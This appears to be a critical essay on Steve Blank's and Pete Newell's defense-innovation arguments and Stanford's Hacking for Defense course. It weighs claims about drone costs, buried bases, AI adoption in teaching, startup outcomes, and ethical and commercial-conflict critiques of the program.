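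The cycle is Newell's, and he calls it his own in The Cipher Brief's *The Drone War's Real Problem Isn't Technology* (2026), where he makes the same case as Blank in much the same words. A Naval Postgraduate School (2026) newsletter had summarized Newell's argument four days before Blank's post, so the agreement between Blank and Newell shouldn't count as two separate opinions.

Both men compare drones to the roadside bombs of Iraq and Afghanistan. Bomb-makers used cheap commercial parts, shared designs informally, and switched triggers within weeks when the Americans fielded a jammer. The bombs in Helmand also posed a different problem from those in Baghdad, so no single solution could work everywhere. The US spent more than $75 billion countering the threat. Newell contrasts this with the Rapid Equipping Force, which he led from 2010 to 2013. Any soldier could send it a ten-line description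 of a problem. It aimed to respond within 90 days, sometimes did so within 72 hours, and moved 170 programs into production before the Army disbanded it in 2021.

The comparison makes a good case for speed. But Newell says the US lost the fight against roadside bombs, and his unit was in the field at the time, doing much of what he now recommends. The unit may have been too small, but neither he nor Blank shows that a bigger one would have won. Newell also has a commercial interest in these methods through his firm, BMNT, and Blank's post begins and ends by inviting the new executives to a conference on them.

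### Cheap drones, expensive missiles and tunnels

In April 2026, Blank argued in *Nowhere Is Safe* that drones in Ukraine and in that year's war with Iran had put anything valuable on the earth's surface at risk, including refineries, data centers and desalination plants. American air defenses were designed to stop tens or hundreds of costly aircraft and missiles, not thousands of cheap drones.

He and Newell write that an Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone costs about $20,000, and that the US has fired Stinger missiles costing $400,000 each at these drones. If 100 Shaheds attack and every Stinger hits, the attacker has spent $2 million and the defender $40 million. Kirchhoff and Shah put the price of the missiles that Ukraine used against the same drones at $140,000 to $500,000 each, or 7 to 25 times the price of the target.

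However, Newell also mentions interceptor drones that cost $14,500 each and have made more than 1,000 kills in Ukraine. At that price, stopping 100 Shaheds costs $1.45 million with one interceptor per Shahed, or $2.9 million with two. This almost eliminates the defender's cost disadvantage, which suggests that it comes more from the choice of weapon than from anything permanent about drones. These prices all come from people campaigning to change what the Pentagon buys, and I would want independent figures before relying on the exact ratios. The comparison also leaves out the value of the target, since a $400,000 missile is a bargain if it saves an aircraft worth hundreds of millions, as long as the supply of missiles lasts.

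To illustrate the threat, Blank cites Ukraine's Spider's Web raid, which by his figures used 117 drones smuggled in shipping containers to strike bombers inside Russia. He also says Ukraine has covered about 500 miles of road with anti-drone netting and aims to cover 2,500 by the end of 2026. He blames the US Air Force for drawing the wrong lesson from the 1991 Gulf War. After American bombs destroyed Iraq's aircraft shelters, the Air Force decided that shelters weren't worth building and planned to scatter its aircraft among remote airfields instead. In 2026, Iran hit American aircraft parked in the open.

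Blank proposes putting command posts, ammunition, fuel and hard-to-replace aircraft in shallow tunnels, 15 to 30 feet down, as a compromise between nets, which are cheap but weak, and concrete bunkers, which take years to build. Crews could lay prefabricated sections in trenches, or small boring machines could dig perhaps a hundred meters a week. As evidence that tunnels survive, he says Israel has destroyed only about 40 percent of Gaza's in two and a half years of war, despite controlling the air and the ground.

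The case for burying some things, such as fuel and command posts, seems good to me. The case for a large program is incomplete, because Blank's argument is about cost and he never says what a tunnel would cost. Tunnels are also vulnerable at their entrances. *Subterranean Warfare*, his follow-up later in 2026, describes American strikes on tunnel entrances in Iran and the idea of sealing nuclear material inside a mountain instead of destroying it. An enemy could make buried American aircraft useless in the same way, by trapping them inside. Blank recommends extra exits and rapid runway repair, but each adds to the unknown cost.

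In the first article, Blank wrote that Iran had "destroyed" an early-warning aircraft and several tankers. In the follow-up, he wrote that Iranian weapons had damaged one early-warning aircraft and five tankers. He also disclosed that he had invested in companies in this field since the first article. The follow-up calls for a new Pentagon office for underground warfare and names companies that might supply it. Blank formed this view before he invested, but he now stands to profit if the Pentagon agrees.

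Other analysts are more optimistic about defending targets above ground. The Institute for the Study of War's *A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics* begins its list of changes with how well integrated air and missile defenses have worked, even against intensive attacks. Blank mentions thousands of successful interceptions in the Iran war, but replies that enough weapons got through to damage or destroy hundreds of buildings at American bases in eight countries. Both points can be true, and how much to bury depends on how much damage the missiles and drones that get through are likely to do.

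### What Blank says about AI

Blank writes about AI mostly as a race that the faster adopter wins. *Anthropic Mythos* (Blank, 2026) discusses an AI model from Anthropic that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Blank predicted that within a year such tools would give unskilled attackers abilities that only governments had before. He also predicted that spy agencies would lose access to their targets as companies patched the flaws the agencies had been using. He expected large companies to patch quickly, but county water utilities and regional hospitals to stay exposed for years.

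He expects whichever side adopts AI faster to gain an advantage that doubles every four months. A response that would be adequate today would be eight times too slow after a year and 64 times too slow after two. He doesn't say where the four months come from or what is doubling, so the numbers should be read as an illustration of exponential growth, not a forecast. They also hold only if defenders don't improve, though he hopes AI-driven defenses will eventually restore a balance. His claim that some of the flaws were exploits that governments had built over decades also needs evidence, because finding a flaw doesn't show that anyone was using it.

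His proposed remedies are more useful than the arithmetic. He wants exercises that measure the gap between attackers and defenders, records of how long each organization takes to deploy a fix, and contracts that specify how fast a product must improve instead of listing its features. None of these would restrict what AI companies may build or release.

Blank has written about AI safety, but mostly earlier. In *Playing With Fire*, written when GPT-4 appeared, Blank (2023) compared the model's possible impact to that of nuclear weapons and several other inventions combined, and called a six-month pause in training stronger systems "not unreasonable". He wanted AI researchers to copy the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. He pointed out that the biologists had no profit motive,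 whereas companies and investors were driving AI.

In *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, published that November, Blank (2023) warned against regulating new technology too early and suggested that the leading AI companies had gone to Congress to protect their lead. The two positions are compatible if researchers write the rules and Congress doesn't regulate. But the profit motive he had identified is the main reason to doubt that companies would follow voluntary rules, and he didn't say who would enforce them.

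Blank's most serious piece on human control of military AI predates the invasion of Ukraine. *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* (Blank, 2021) describes RYAN, a Soviet program that weighed 40,000 factors to calculate Soviet power relative to American power. Soviet leaders considered anything above 70 percent stable. By 1983 the program's figure was 45 percent, and spies who thought Moscow was paranoid still reported the warning signs their bosses expected. When NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons that November, Soviet air units went on alert. Blank concluded that the software had amplified fears its users already held, and he asked, without giving an answer, where and when humans should be "in the loop".

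Blank's 2026 articles on drones, purchasing and Mythos don't return to his 2021 warning. They don't discuss when a weapon may choose its own target, or mention that year's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, even though Mythos is Anthropic's model. In *Subterranean Warfare* he proposes autonomous drills that could destroy buried targets, but doesn't say who would authorize the explosion. The omission is strange because his warning has aged well. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a discussion with Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, presents generals' excessive trust in their dashboards as the main danger.

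### How much have drones changed war?

Stacie Pettyjohn, a defense analyst, accepts that small drones have transformed close fighting but warns against learning the wrong lessons. In The Cipher Brief's *What the US Can Learn from Ukraine's Drone Revolution*, she says they can't match the volume or power of other weapons' fire, partly because their cheap radios interfere with one another. Better radios would cost more. Operators also need a lot of training, which limits how quickly an army can add them. Kirchhoff and Shah lend her caution some support, citing an estimate that Ukraine was losing 5,000 drones a month while Russian jammers stood every six miles along the front.

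The reply to Pettyjohn starts with the casualties drones cause in Ukraine, which ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War* puts at 80 percent of the total. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Autonomous Ukraine*, Horowitz says that millions of drones are fundamentally changing how countries fight and that "mass is back". These are good reasons to buy many drones and to defend against them, which Pettyjohn doesn't dispute, but they don't show that drones can take ground or replace artillery. In a 2024 interview with The CyberWire, Blank answered complaints about quality by saying that new weapons are almost always worse than existing ones on the first day. He pointed out that Ukraine had gone from about five drone makers to more than 200.

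Others think the focus on technology neglects the people who use it. In *Conflict in Focus*, a series on the war from the Washington think tank CSIS, the retired general Ben Hodges worries that talk of drones makes people forget soldiers who are well trained, well led and determined to win. McFaul, the center's principal investigator, made a similar point when it hosted Pentagon technology officials in February 2023. According to CISAC's *Department of Defense Delegation Joins FSI Scholars for Panel*, he told them that counting tanks and missiles had misled analysts, including himself, and that they needed a way to measure the will to fight. So even people at the center don't all see the war as a lesson about startups. Blank could fairly reply that the Pentagon can buy better equipment sooner than it can measure morale.

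Taiwan is the harder test, because it is the war the Pentagon most wants to deter. The Institute for the Study of War thinks some lessons from Ukraine would apply there directly, since a successful invasion ends in ground combat, while others need "major adaptation". Kirchhoff and Shah call Taiwan "infinitely more difficult to defend". China could blockade the island and knock out its power and internet in the first days, and the war might be effectively over before the US could stop it. (They also put 7,000 miles of ocean between Taipei and permanent American forces. That is wrong, since the US has large bases on Okinawa, about 400 miles away.)

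Much of what impressed Blank in 2022 depended on Ukraine's land border. The former Uber executive's charity could get equipment from the US to Ukraine in under 90 hours, through Amsterdam and Warsaw and then by truck, but nobody could do that for a blockaded Taiwan. Kasapoglu finds in *Ukraine's Drone War* that Ukraine's drone production still relies heavily on Chinese components and materials, which would be a problem in a war over Taiwan because China would be the enemy.

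Kirchhoff and Shah report that Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, wants Taiwan to create its own Defense Innovation Unit and become a "porcupine" that is too dangerous to invade. Blank and Newell could add that they recommend a way of adapting, not a particular drone, and both stress that a Chinese swarm would be a different problem from anything at the Ukrainian front. But their cycle takes weeks to deliver a rough solution, and Taiwan may not have that long. Taiwan would have to do most of its adapting before the war, without an enemy to learn from.

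## Does the training produce national security innovators?

Blank and Newell want the Pentagon to work out what the problem is before it buys anything, and they teach students to do this in Hacking for Defense. A good way to start assessing the training is to compare a team's problem in the first week with its problem in the last.

### How teams change the problem

In spring 2026 a team named Noctua began with the complaint that special operators can't detect drones without exposing their own position. Radar finds a drone by sending out radio waves, which an enemy can trace to their source. A passive detector sends nothing, and often listens for the radio link between the drone and its pilot. Blank reported that by the end of the ten-week course, the team had decided that ordinary foot soldiers and people defending bases also lacked early warning, and that they needed it for every type of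 drone, including those that emit no radio signal.

Drones without a radio link matter most to anyone building a detector. They follow a preset route, or their pilots steer them through a fiber-optic cable, so a device that listens for radio signals would miss them. A supplier who took the original request literally could have delivered such a device.

Several other teams instead narrowed a problem that was too big. Weapons Without Wait started with rebuilding the country's capacity to make munitions and ended with affordable, certified munitions for small drones, produced near the troops who need them. IonX went from securing America's supply of rare earths to helping mineral processors find and test better chemicals. SwarmShield's sponsor complained, as Blank does, about shooting down cheap drones with expensive interceptors. The team narrowed this to designing guidance that lets a disposable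 drone find and hit an attacker at night.

Five of the eight teams Blank named worked on drones or their supply. Besides Noctua, SwarmShield and Weapons Without Wait, Fuel Forge designed hydrogen stations to fuel drones near the front, and Tessellate studied why drone missions don't scale up. Military and other government sponsors supplied the problems, so the emphasis on drones reflects the sponsors' concerns more than the students' interests.

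The new problem statements are sensible, but Blank doesn't report whether the sponsors accepted them or changed what they planned to buy. He reports the amount of work instead. In 2026, 42 students carried out 1,132 interviews. The year before, according to Blank (2025), in *Hacking for Defense @ Stanford 2025*, 41 students carried out 1,106. Both work out at 27 per student. (Figures per team are less certain, because Blank's 2026 post gives nine teams in one place and eight in another. The average was therefore either 126 or 142 interviews, compared with 138 for the eight teams of 2025.)

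Blank says AI made interviewing more efficient in 2026, but the number of interviews per student didn't rise. Students may have held better interviews, or they may have used the saved time to build prototypes. The count is also easy to inflate, and Blank says students already pad it in Lean LaunchPad, the startup class that Hacking for Defense grew out of.

### Grading students on their use of AI

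Since autumn 2024, the center's great power course had required students to use AI and graded them on how they used it. Volmar, who led the effort, told Stanford Report in *AI takes central role in national security classes* that current models are the worst they will ever be, so the instructors might as well prepare students for better ones.

The requirement changed how students did the reading. Under the written policy that Blank, Felter and Volmar gave the class, students did not have to read complete texts after the first lesson. They used AI to get through long lists of policy documents and had to check the results against credible sources. They were not allowed to enter interviewees' names or confidential information into the tools.

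Blank reports in *Teaching National Security Policy with AI* that students came up with some of the more inventive uses of AI. For the first two weeks, one team couldn't reach its sponsor, a member of a congressional caucus on defense modernization, so it had AI play the sponsor. The team found this useful and kept rehearsing interviews that way. A team advising on Pentagon loans asked AI to criticize its hypotheses and got objections with links to published scholars. The team studying electricity for AI noticed that ChatGPT sometimes invented facts, so it started checking summaries in Perplexity, a search tool that cites its sources.

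Blank concluded that AI had "vastly enhanced and accelerated" every team's learning. The evidence for this is weak. The instructors had told students to showcase the value AI added, and graded them on it, so students had an incentive to report successes. Blank also doesn't compare their work with the memos of earlier classes. One student, Jackson Painter, was more measured. He told Stanford Report that AI was valuable for handling large amounts of information, but that the course had convinced him interviews were irreplaceable, because people know details that AI misses.

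### Bad ideas, faster

By spring 2026 AI could both summarize documents and build products, and Blank's tone changed. He wrote that rapid prototyping in Hacking for Defense had let teams "make bad ideas go faster". In the past, a prototype showed that a team could build something and had thought about its users. Now a team could produce one in hours, and students mistook a polished product for an understanding of the people who would have to use, approve and pay for it.

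Blank describes the damage in most detail for Lean LaunchPad, in a four-part series that begins with *The Year AI Came For Us*. The instructors were delighted when every team arrived with a finished product, and Blank admits they were slow to see the trouble. The people students interviewed reacted to the product instead of explaining their own problems. Teams collected compliments and grew attached to their first idea. Earlier teams had typically changed direction three or four times, but these teams did so late or not at all, even though changing the product now took almost no effort. Blank calls the result "evidence theater".

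The instructors also had students interview simulated customers and compare the answers with those of real people. Blank told Ethier that half of the simulated interviews were hallucinated. Neither Blank nor Ethier gives the number of interviews or explains how the class judged them, so the figure is only a rough guide. But it is relevant to the 2024 experiment, in which mock interviews had been one of the successes. Interviewing a simulated official is useful for practicing questions, but the answers aren't evidence of what the real official thinks.

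The conflict over AI summaries is sharper. In 2024 the instructors told students that AI would help them find patterns across their interviews, and one team uploaded many interviews at once and asked for themes the team had missed. In 2026 Blank said AI summaries of interviews had caused teams to miss insights. Students had good slides but couldn't defend their assumptions, which he called "learning debt".

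For Hacking for Defense, Blank's first remedy was modest. Future teams will still bring a prototype to the first class, but along with it they must bring explicit hypotheses and the experiments that would test them. Over the summer he and his colleagues went further with Lean LaunchPad. The draft syllabus drops the term "minimum viable product" and calls whatever a team brings on the first day an "initial untested product". The nine weeks then follow the center's motto, "think deeply, act quickly":

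- In weeks 1 to 4, teams map everyone who could affect whether the product gets used, and interview them. They may show only a "snippet", a small part of the product that tests one hypothesis.
- Each week they also run simulated interviews and compare them with live ones. The live interviews decide which simulated answers were right.
- At the end of week 4, each team must show evidence that it should proceed, or change direction.
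- In weeks 5 to 9, teams look for a "design partner", an organization that commits staff time, data or access to help develop the product.

Under these rules, a team like Noctua that arrived with a complete drone detector might show soldiers only the warning message and ask what they would do with ten seconds' notice. If they answered "nothing", the team would know before demonstrating the detector that it needs a longer range.

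The redesign is a reasonable response to what went wrong. Design partners are its weakest part, because Blank expects students to exaggerate these partnerships and to settle for the first partner they find rather than the best opportunity. Military units may also be slower to commit than companies. Blank calls the syllabus a hypothesis and plans to test it in the Stanford classes. He also scheduled a conference for November 2026 to show instructors a revised syllabus for Hacking for Defense.

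### Universities, startups and careers

Hacking for Defense has spread. Blank's figure of 70 universities is about right, although another of his posts gives more than 60 in the US plus 17 in the UK, and a spokesperson for the program told Contreras 66. In 2020 there were 44 in the US, according to *Year in Review 2020* by the Common Mission Project, the nonprofit that promotes the course. Universities evidently want to teach it, but federal money has helped. Congress began funding the program the year after it started, according to an article that the Common Mission Project republished.

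Contreras's article in Inc. credits the program with 78 startups. That figure also comes from the spokesperson, along with almost 4,000 students and more than 1,000 projects, so at most about one project in 13 became a company. The Common Mission Project now claims 85 startups and $400 million in follow-on funding. It lists the amounts for five of them:

| Company | Product | Funding |
|---|---|---|
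| Capella Space | Radar satellite images | $239 million |
| Vannevar Labs | Analysis of foreign-language intelligence | $87 million |
| Ethos | Training software | $34 million |
| Zenith Aerospace | Aircraft that stay up for years | $7.9 million |
| Anthro Energy | Batteries that soldiers can wear | $7 million |

These add up to about $375 million. If both totals cover the same companies, the other 80 share roughly $25 million, an average of about $300,000 each. Capella and Vannevar account for four-fifths of the money, so the program's financial record depends on how much the course contributed to those two companies.

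Capella was in the first class, in 2016, and raised money soon afterwards. Its satellites use radar, which works at night and through cloud, and it had one in orbit by August 2020. The ten-week course may have helped the founders find customers, but it can't account for four years of satellite engineering. The course's influence on Vannevar is harder to trace, and the course website doesn't list the company among its success stories.

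Ethos provides better evidence, though it is a much smaller company. Its founder, Andrew Powell, was a business student with a background in education technology and no defense experience. The course matched his team with the Air Force's Air Combat Command, which wanted to train pilots faster. After more than 100 interviews, the team won an Air Force research contract worth close to $1 million. In 2020, according to the course's website, the company became the first team from the program to win a "Phase III" contract. The website apparently uses the company's earlier name, Learn to Win. Phase III contracts continue a small company's research with money from outside the research program, which suggests that a military customer wants the result. Powell already hoped to work in national security and might have done so without the course, but one can trace the steps from the class to the sponsor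 to a sale.

A company can also count as a success without solving its sponsor's problem. Usul, from the 2024 class, set out to help Pentagon analysts make decisions. It changed direction after the course and now helps defense companies find funding and business opportunities. That may be a good business, but it improves how companies sell to the Pentagon rather than how analysts there make decisions.

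Even companies that stay with a military problem often stall. In *The Warfighters Pipeline*, a Hoover Institution report, Berkenstock and Chung (2025) found that far too many new defense companies depend on research money and never win a "program of record", the lasting budget line that pays for equipment in quantity. Their finding covers the whole industry, but it is a good reason not to treat a list of startups as a list of equipment in use. The Common Mission Project reported a 58 percent "solution adoption rate" in 2020. That would be impressive if adoption meant that troops were using the product, but much less so if it meant that an agency had taken up a recommendation. The Common Mission Project also claims in *Our Mission* that students work ten times faster than traditional research programs, but it gives no data.

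The course may affect careers more than equipment. Blank told Contreras that in the past few years every Stanford team had gone on to develop a defense startup or to work with or for the government. That category is very broad, and some students were already serving in the military when they enrolled. In 2025 all seven teams that applied to a summer program at the Defense Innovation Unit got in, but the unit also sponsors the course, so it wasn't a neutral judge.

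The course seems to have changed some individual students' plans. The Daily Herald described an early student, Sam Gussman, who had expected to become a product manager at Google or Facebook and had never considered an intelligence agency. Blank also surveyed students before and after an early class. He said they came for the interesting problems and left wanting above all to help national defense. The survey is the most direct evidence of an effect on students, but the instructors ran it themselves, and students' motivation at the end of an exciting course may not last.

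Other influences were also pushing students toward national security work. Venture investment in defense startups rose from $0.3 billion in 2019 to $3 billion in 2024, according to Crunchbase figures in Jasmine Sun's March 2025 article for the San Francisco Standard. Students told Sun about the war in Ukraine and the shrinking job market at big technology companies. Marketplace, summarizing its interview with Sun, wrote that some graduates "just need a job". Divya Ganesan, one of the students Sun profiled, became interested in the field through a different Stanford course, on intelligence, though the center later sponsored the group she co-founded for women in national security.

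Sun also found a benefit that is easier to credit to the center: access to senior Pentagon officials, which few student founders elsewhere have. Max Susman, a former Navy SEAL who started a drone company while at Stanford's business school, said he hadn't needed to fly to Washington because he could meet the officials when they visited the center.

None of these figures has a comparison group. The course admits students by application, so the instructors could track the teams they reject as well as those they accept. If both groups went into defense work at similar rates, the course would mainly be selecting people who were already headed into that work.

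### Public service or defense incubator?

Blank originally wanted students to learn his method through public service and to get to know the military. In the class's early years, Newell said its purpose was not to create companies or make money. By 2025 Blank was calling it a "pre-accelerator". In 2026 he wrote that it had become a "national security incubator" and that most teams form defense companies.

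He told Contreras that this was never the aim. He attributes the change to the Pentagon now buying from startups and investors having plenty of money for them, and says the class still does what it did before. There is a practical case for the change, since nobody maintains a student prototype that has no company behind it. But an incubator favors problems that a product can solve. For example, Tessellate concluded that the US has no doctrine for using many drones together, and a startup can't sell a doctrine that the military has to write.

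The teaching team's business ties make the concern more pressing. In 2026 the team included Chris Moran, who runs Lockheed Martin's venture capital arm; Steve Weinstein, a partner at America's Frontier Fund; and Jillian Manus, a venture partner at Shield Capital. Newell's firm, BMNT, is also an early-stage technology incubator, according to EIX's *Students Use Lean Startup to Tackle Defense Challenges*. Lockheed Martin and BMNT sponsored the class that year, and both have contributed to a fund for student teams, according to the Common Mission Project.

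Blank considers experienced practitioners essential because they recognize mistakes they have seen in other startups. He discloses their employers, and nothing in his accounts suggests that any practitioner steered a team for private gain. Still, they see promising companies early and help decide what counts as a good idea. A practitioner whose job is to find investments may be less inclined to tell a team that it can solve its problem without starting a company.

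Other critics object to any military presence at the university. Contreras, then a student reporter, collected their arguments in The Stanford Daily's *‘Hacking for Defense’ class puts Stanford’s relationship with military center stage* (2017). Dan Walls, a doctoral student in Students for Alternatives to Militarism, said the class embedded military functions in a civilian institution. A university spokesperson replied that the military has no say in Stanford's policies and that the class uses only unclassified information. The reply addresses outside control and secrecy, which weren't quite what Walls had objected to.

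Blank himself defended the class by arguing that ending the draft had let presidents and Congress wage "perpetual wars" without involving the public, and that the founders hoped the class would give students a stake in those decisions. Walls replied that a draft makes people bear the burden of a war, whereas a startup that sells to the military gives its founders a reason to support one. Walls has the stronger argument, because the class may well teach students more about war but doesn't expose them to the risks that made the draft a restraint.

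Sun's article revived the argument in 2025. It reported that the Office of Naval Research's initial funding for the center was $1.28 million, a sum the launch announcements did not include. Tianyu Fang, a Stanford alumnus at the think tank New America, told her that exaggerating threats to the US had become profitable. Felter was telling prospective students that their teams would work for "mission achievement" and not for profit. In *Mission over money*, Ganesan (2025) answered critics of her remarks by saying she wants to prevent the next war, not start one. The Stanford Review's *In Defense of Defense Tech* argued that superior military technology keeps the international order stable, and criticized Stanford administrators for once refusing to let business students form a defense technology club.

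Stanford's students don't agree with one another. In 2026 more than a hundred walked out of a commencement speech by Google's chief executive to protest the company's contracts with the American and Israeli governments. Eva Jones, one of the organizers, complained to Katie Drummond of Wired about "defense-propelled career pipelines" at universities, though she didn't name the course.

Another criticism is that students learn to build weapons without learning to ask whether they should. This goes too far as a criticism of the whole center, since its course on AI, autonomy and the future of war makes the ethics of lethal machines a main subject. It is more plausible for Hacking for Defense. Blank's goals for that class include understanding the military's proper role in society, but not deciding which weapons are acceptable. Such decisions do come up, as when a 2016 team nicknamed Skynet used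 computer vision to help autonomous drones identify enemy fighters. Walls also objected to applying a startup's habit of "failing fast" to work in which mistakes kill people.

In the new Lean LaunchPad design, teams must find out which actions a customer will let an AI system take on its own, how reliable the system has to be, and whether anyone can undo the result. Blank treats these as questions about what the customer will accept. For a team building a weapon, the customer is the military, but a mistake could also harm civilians, whom the students won't interview.
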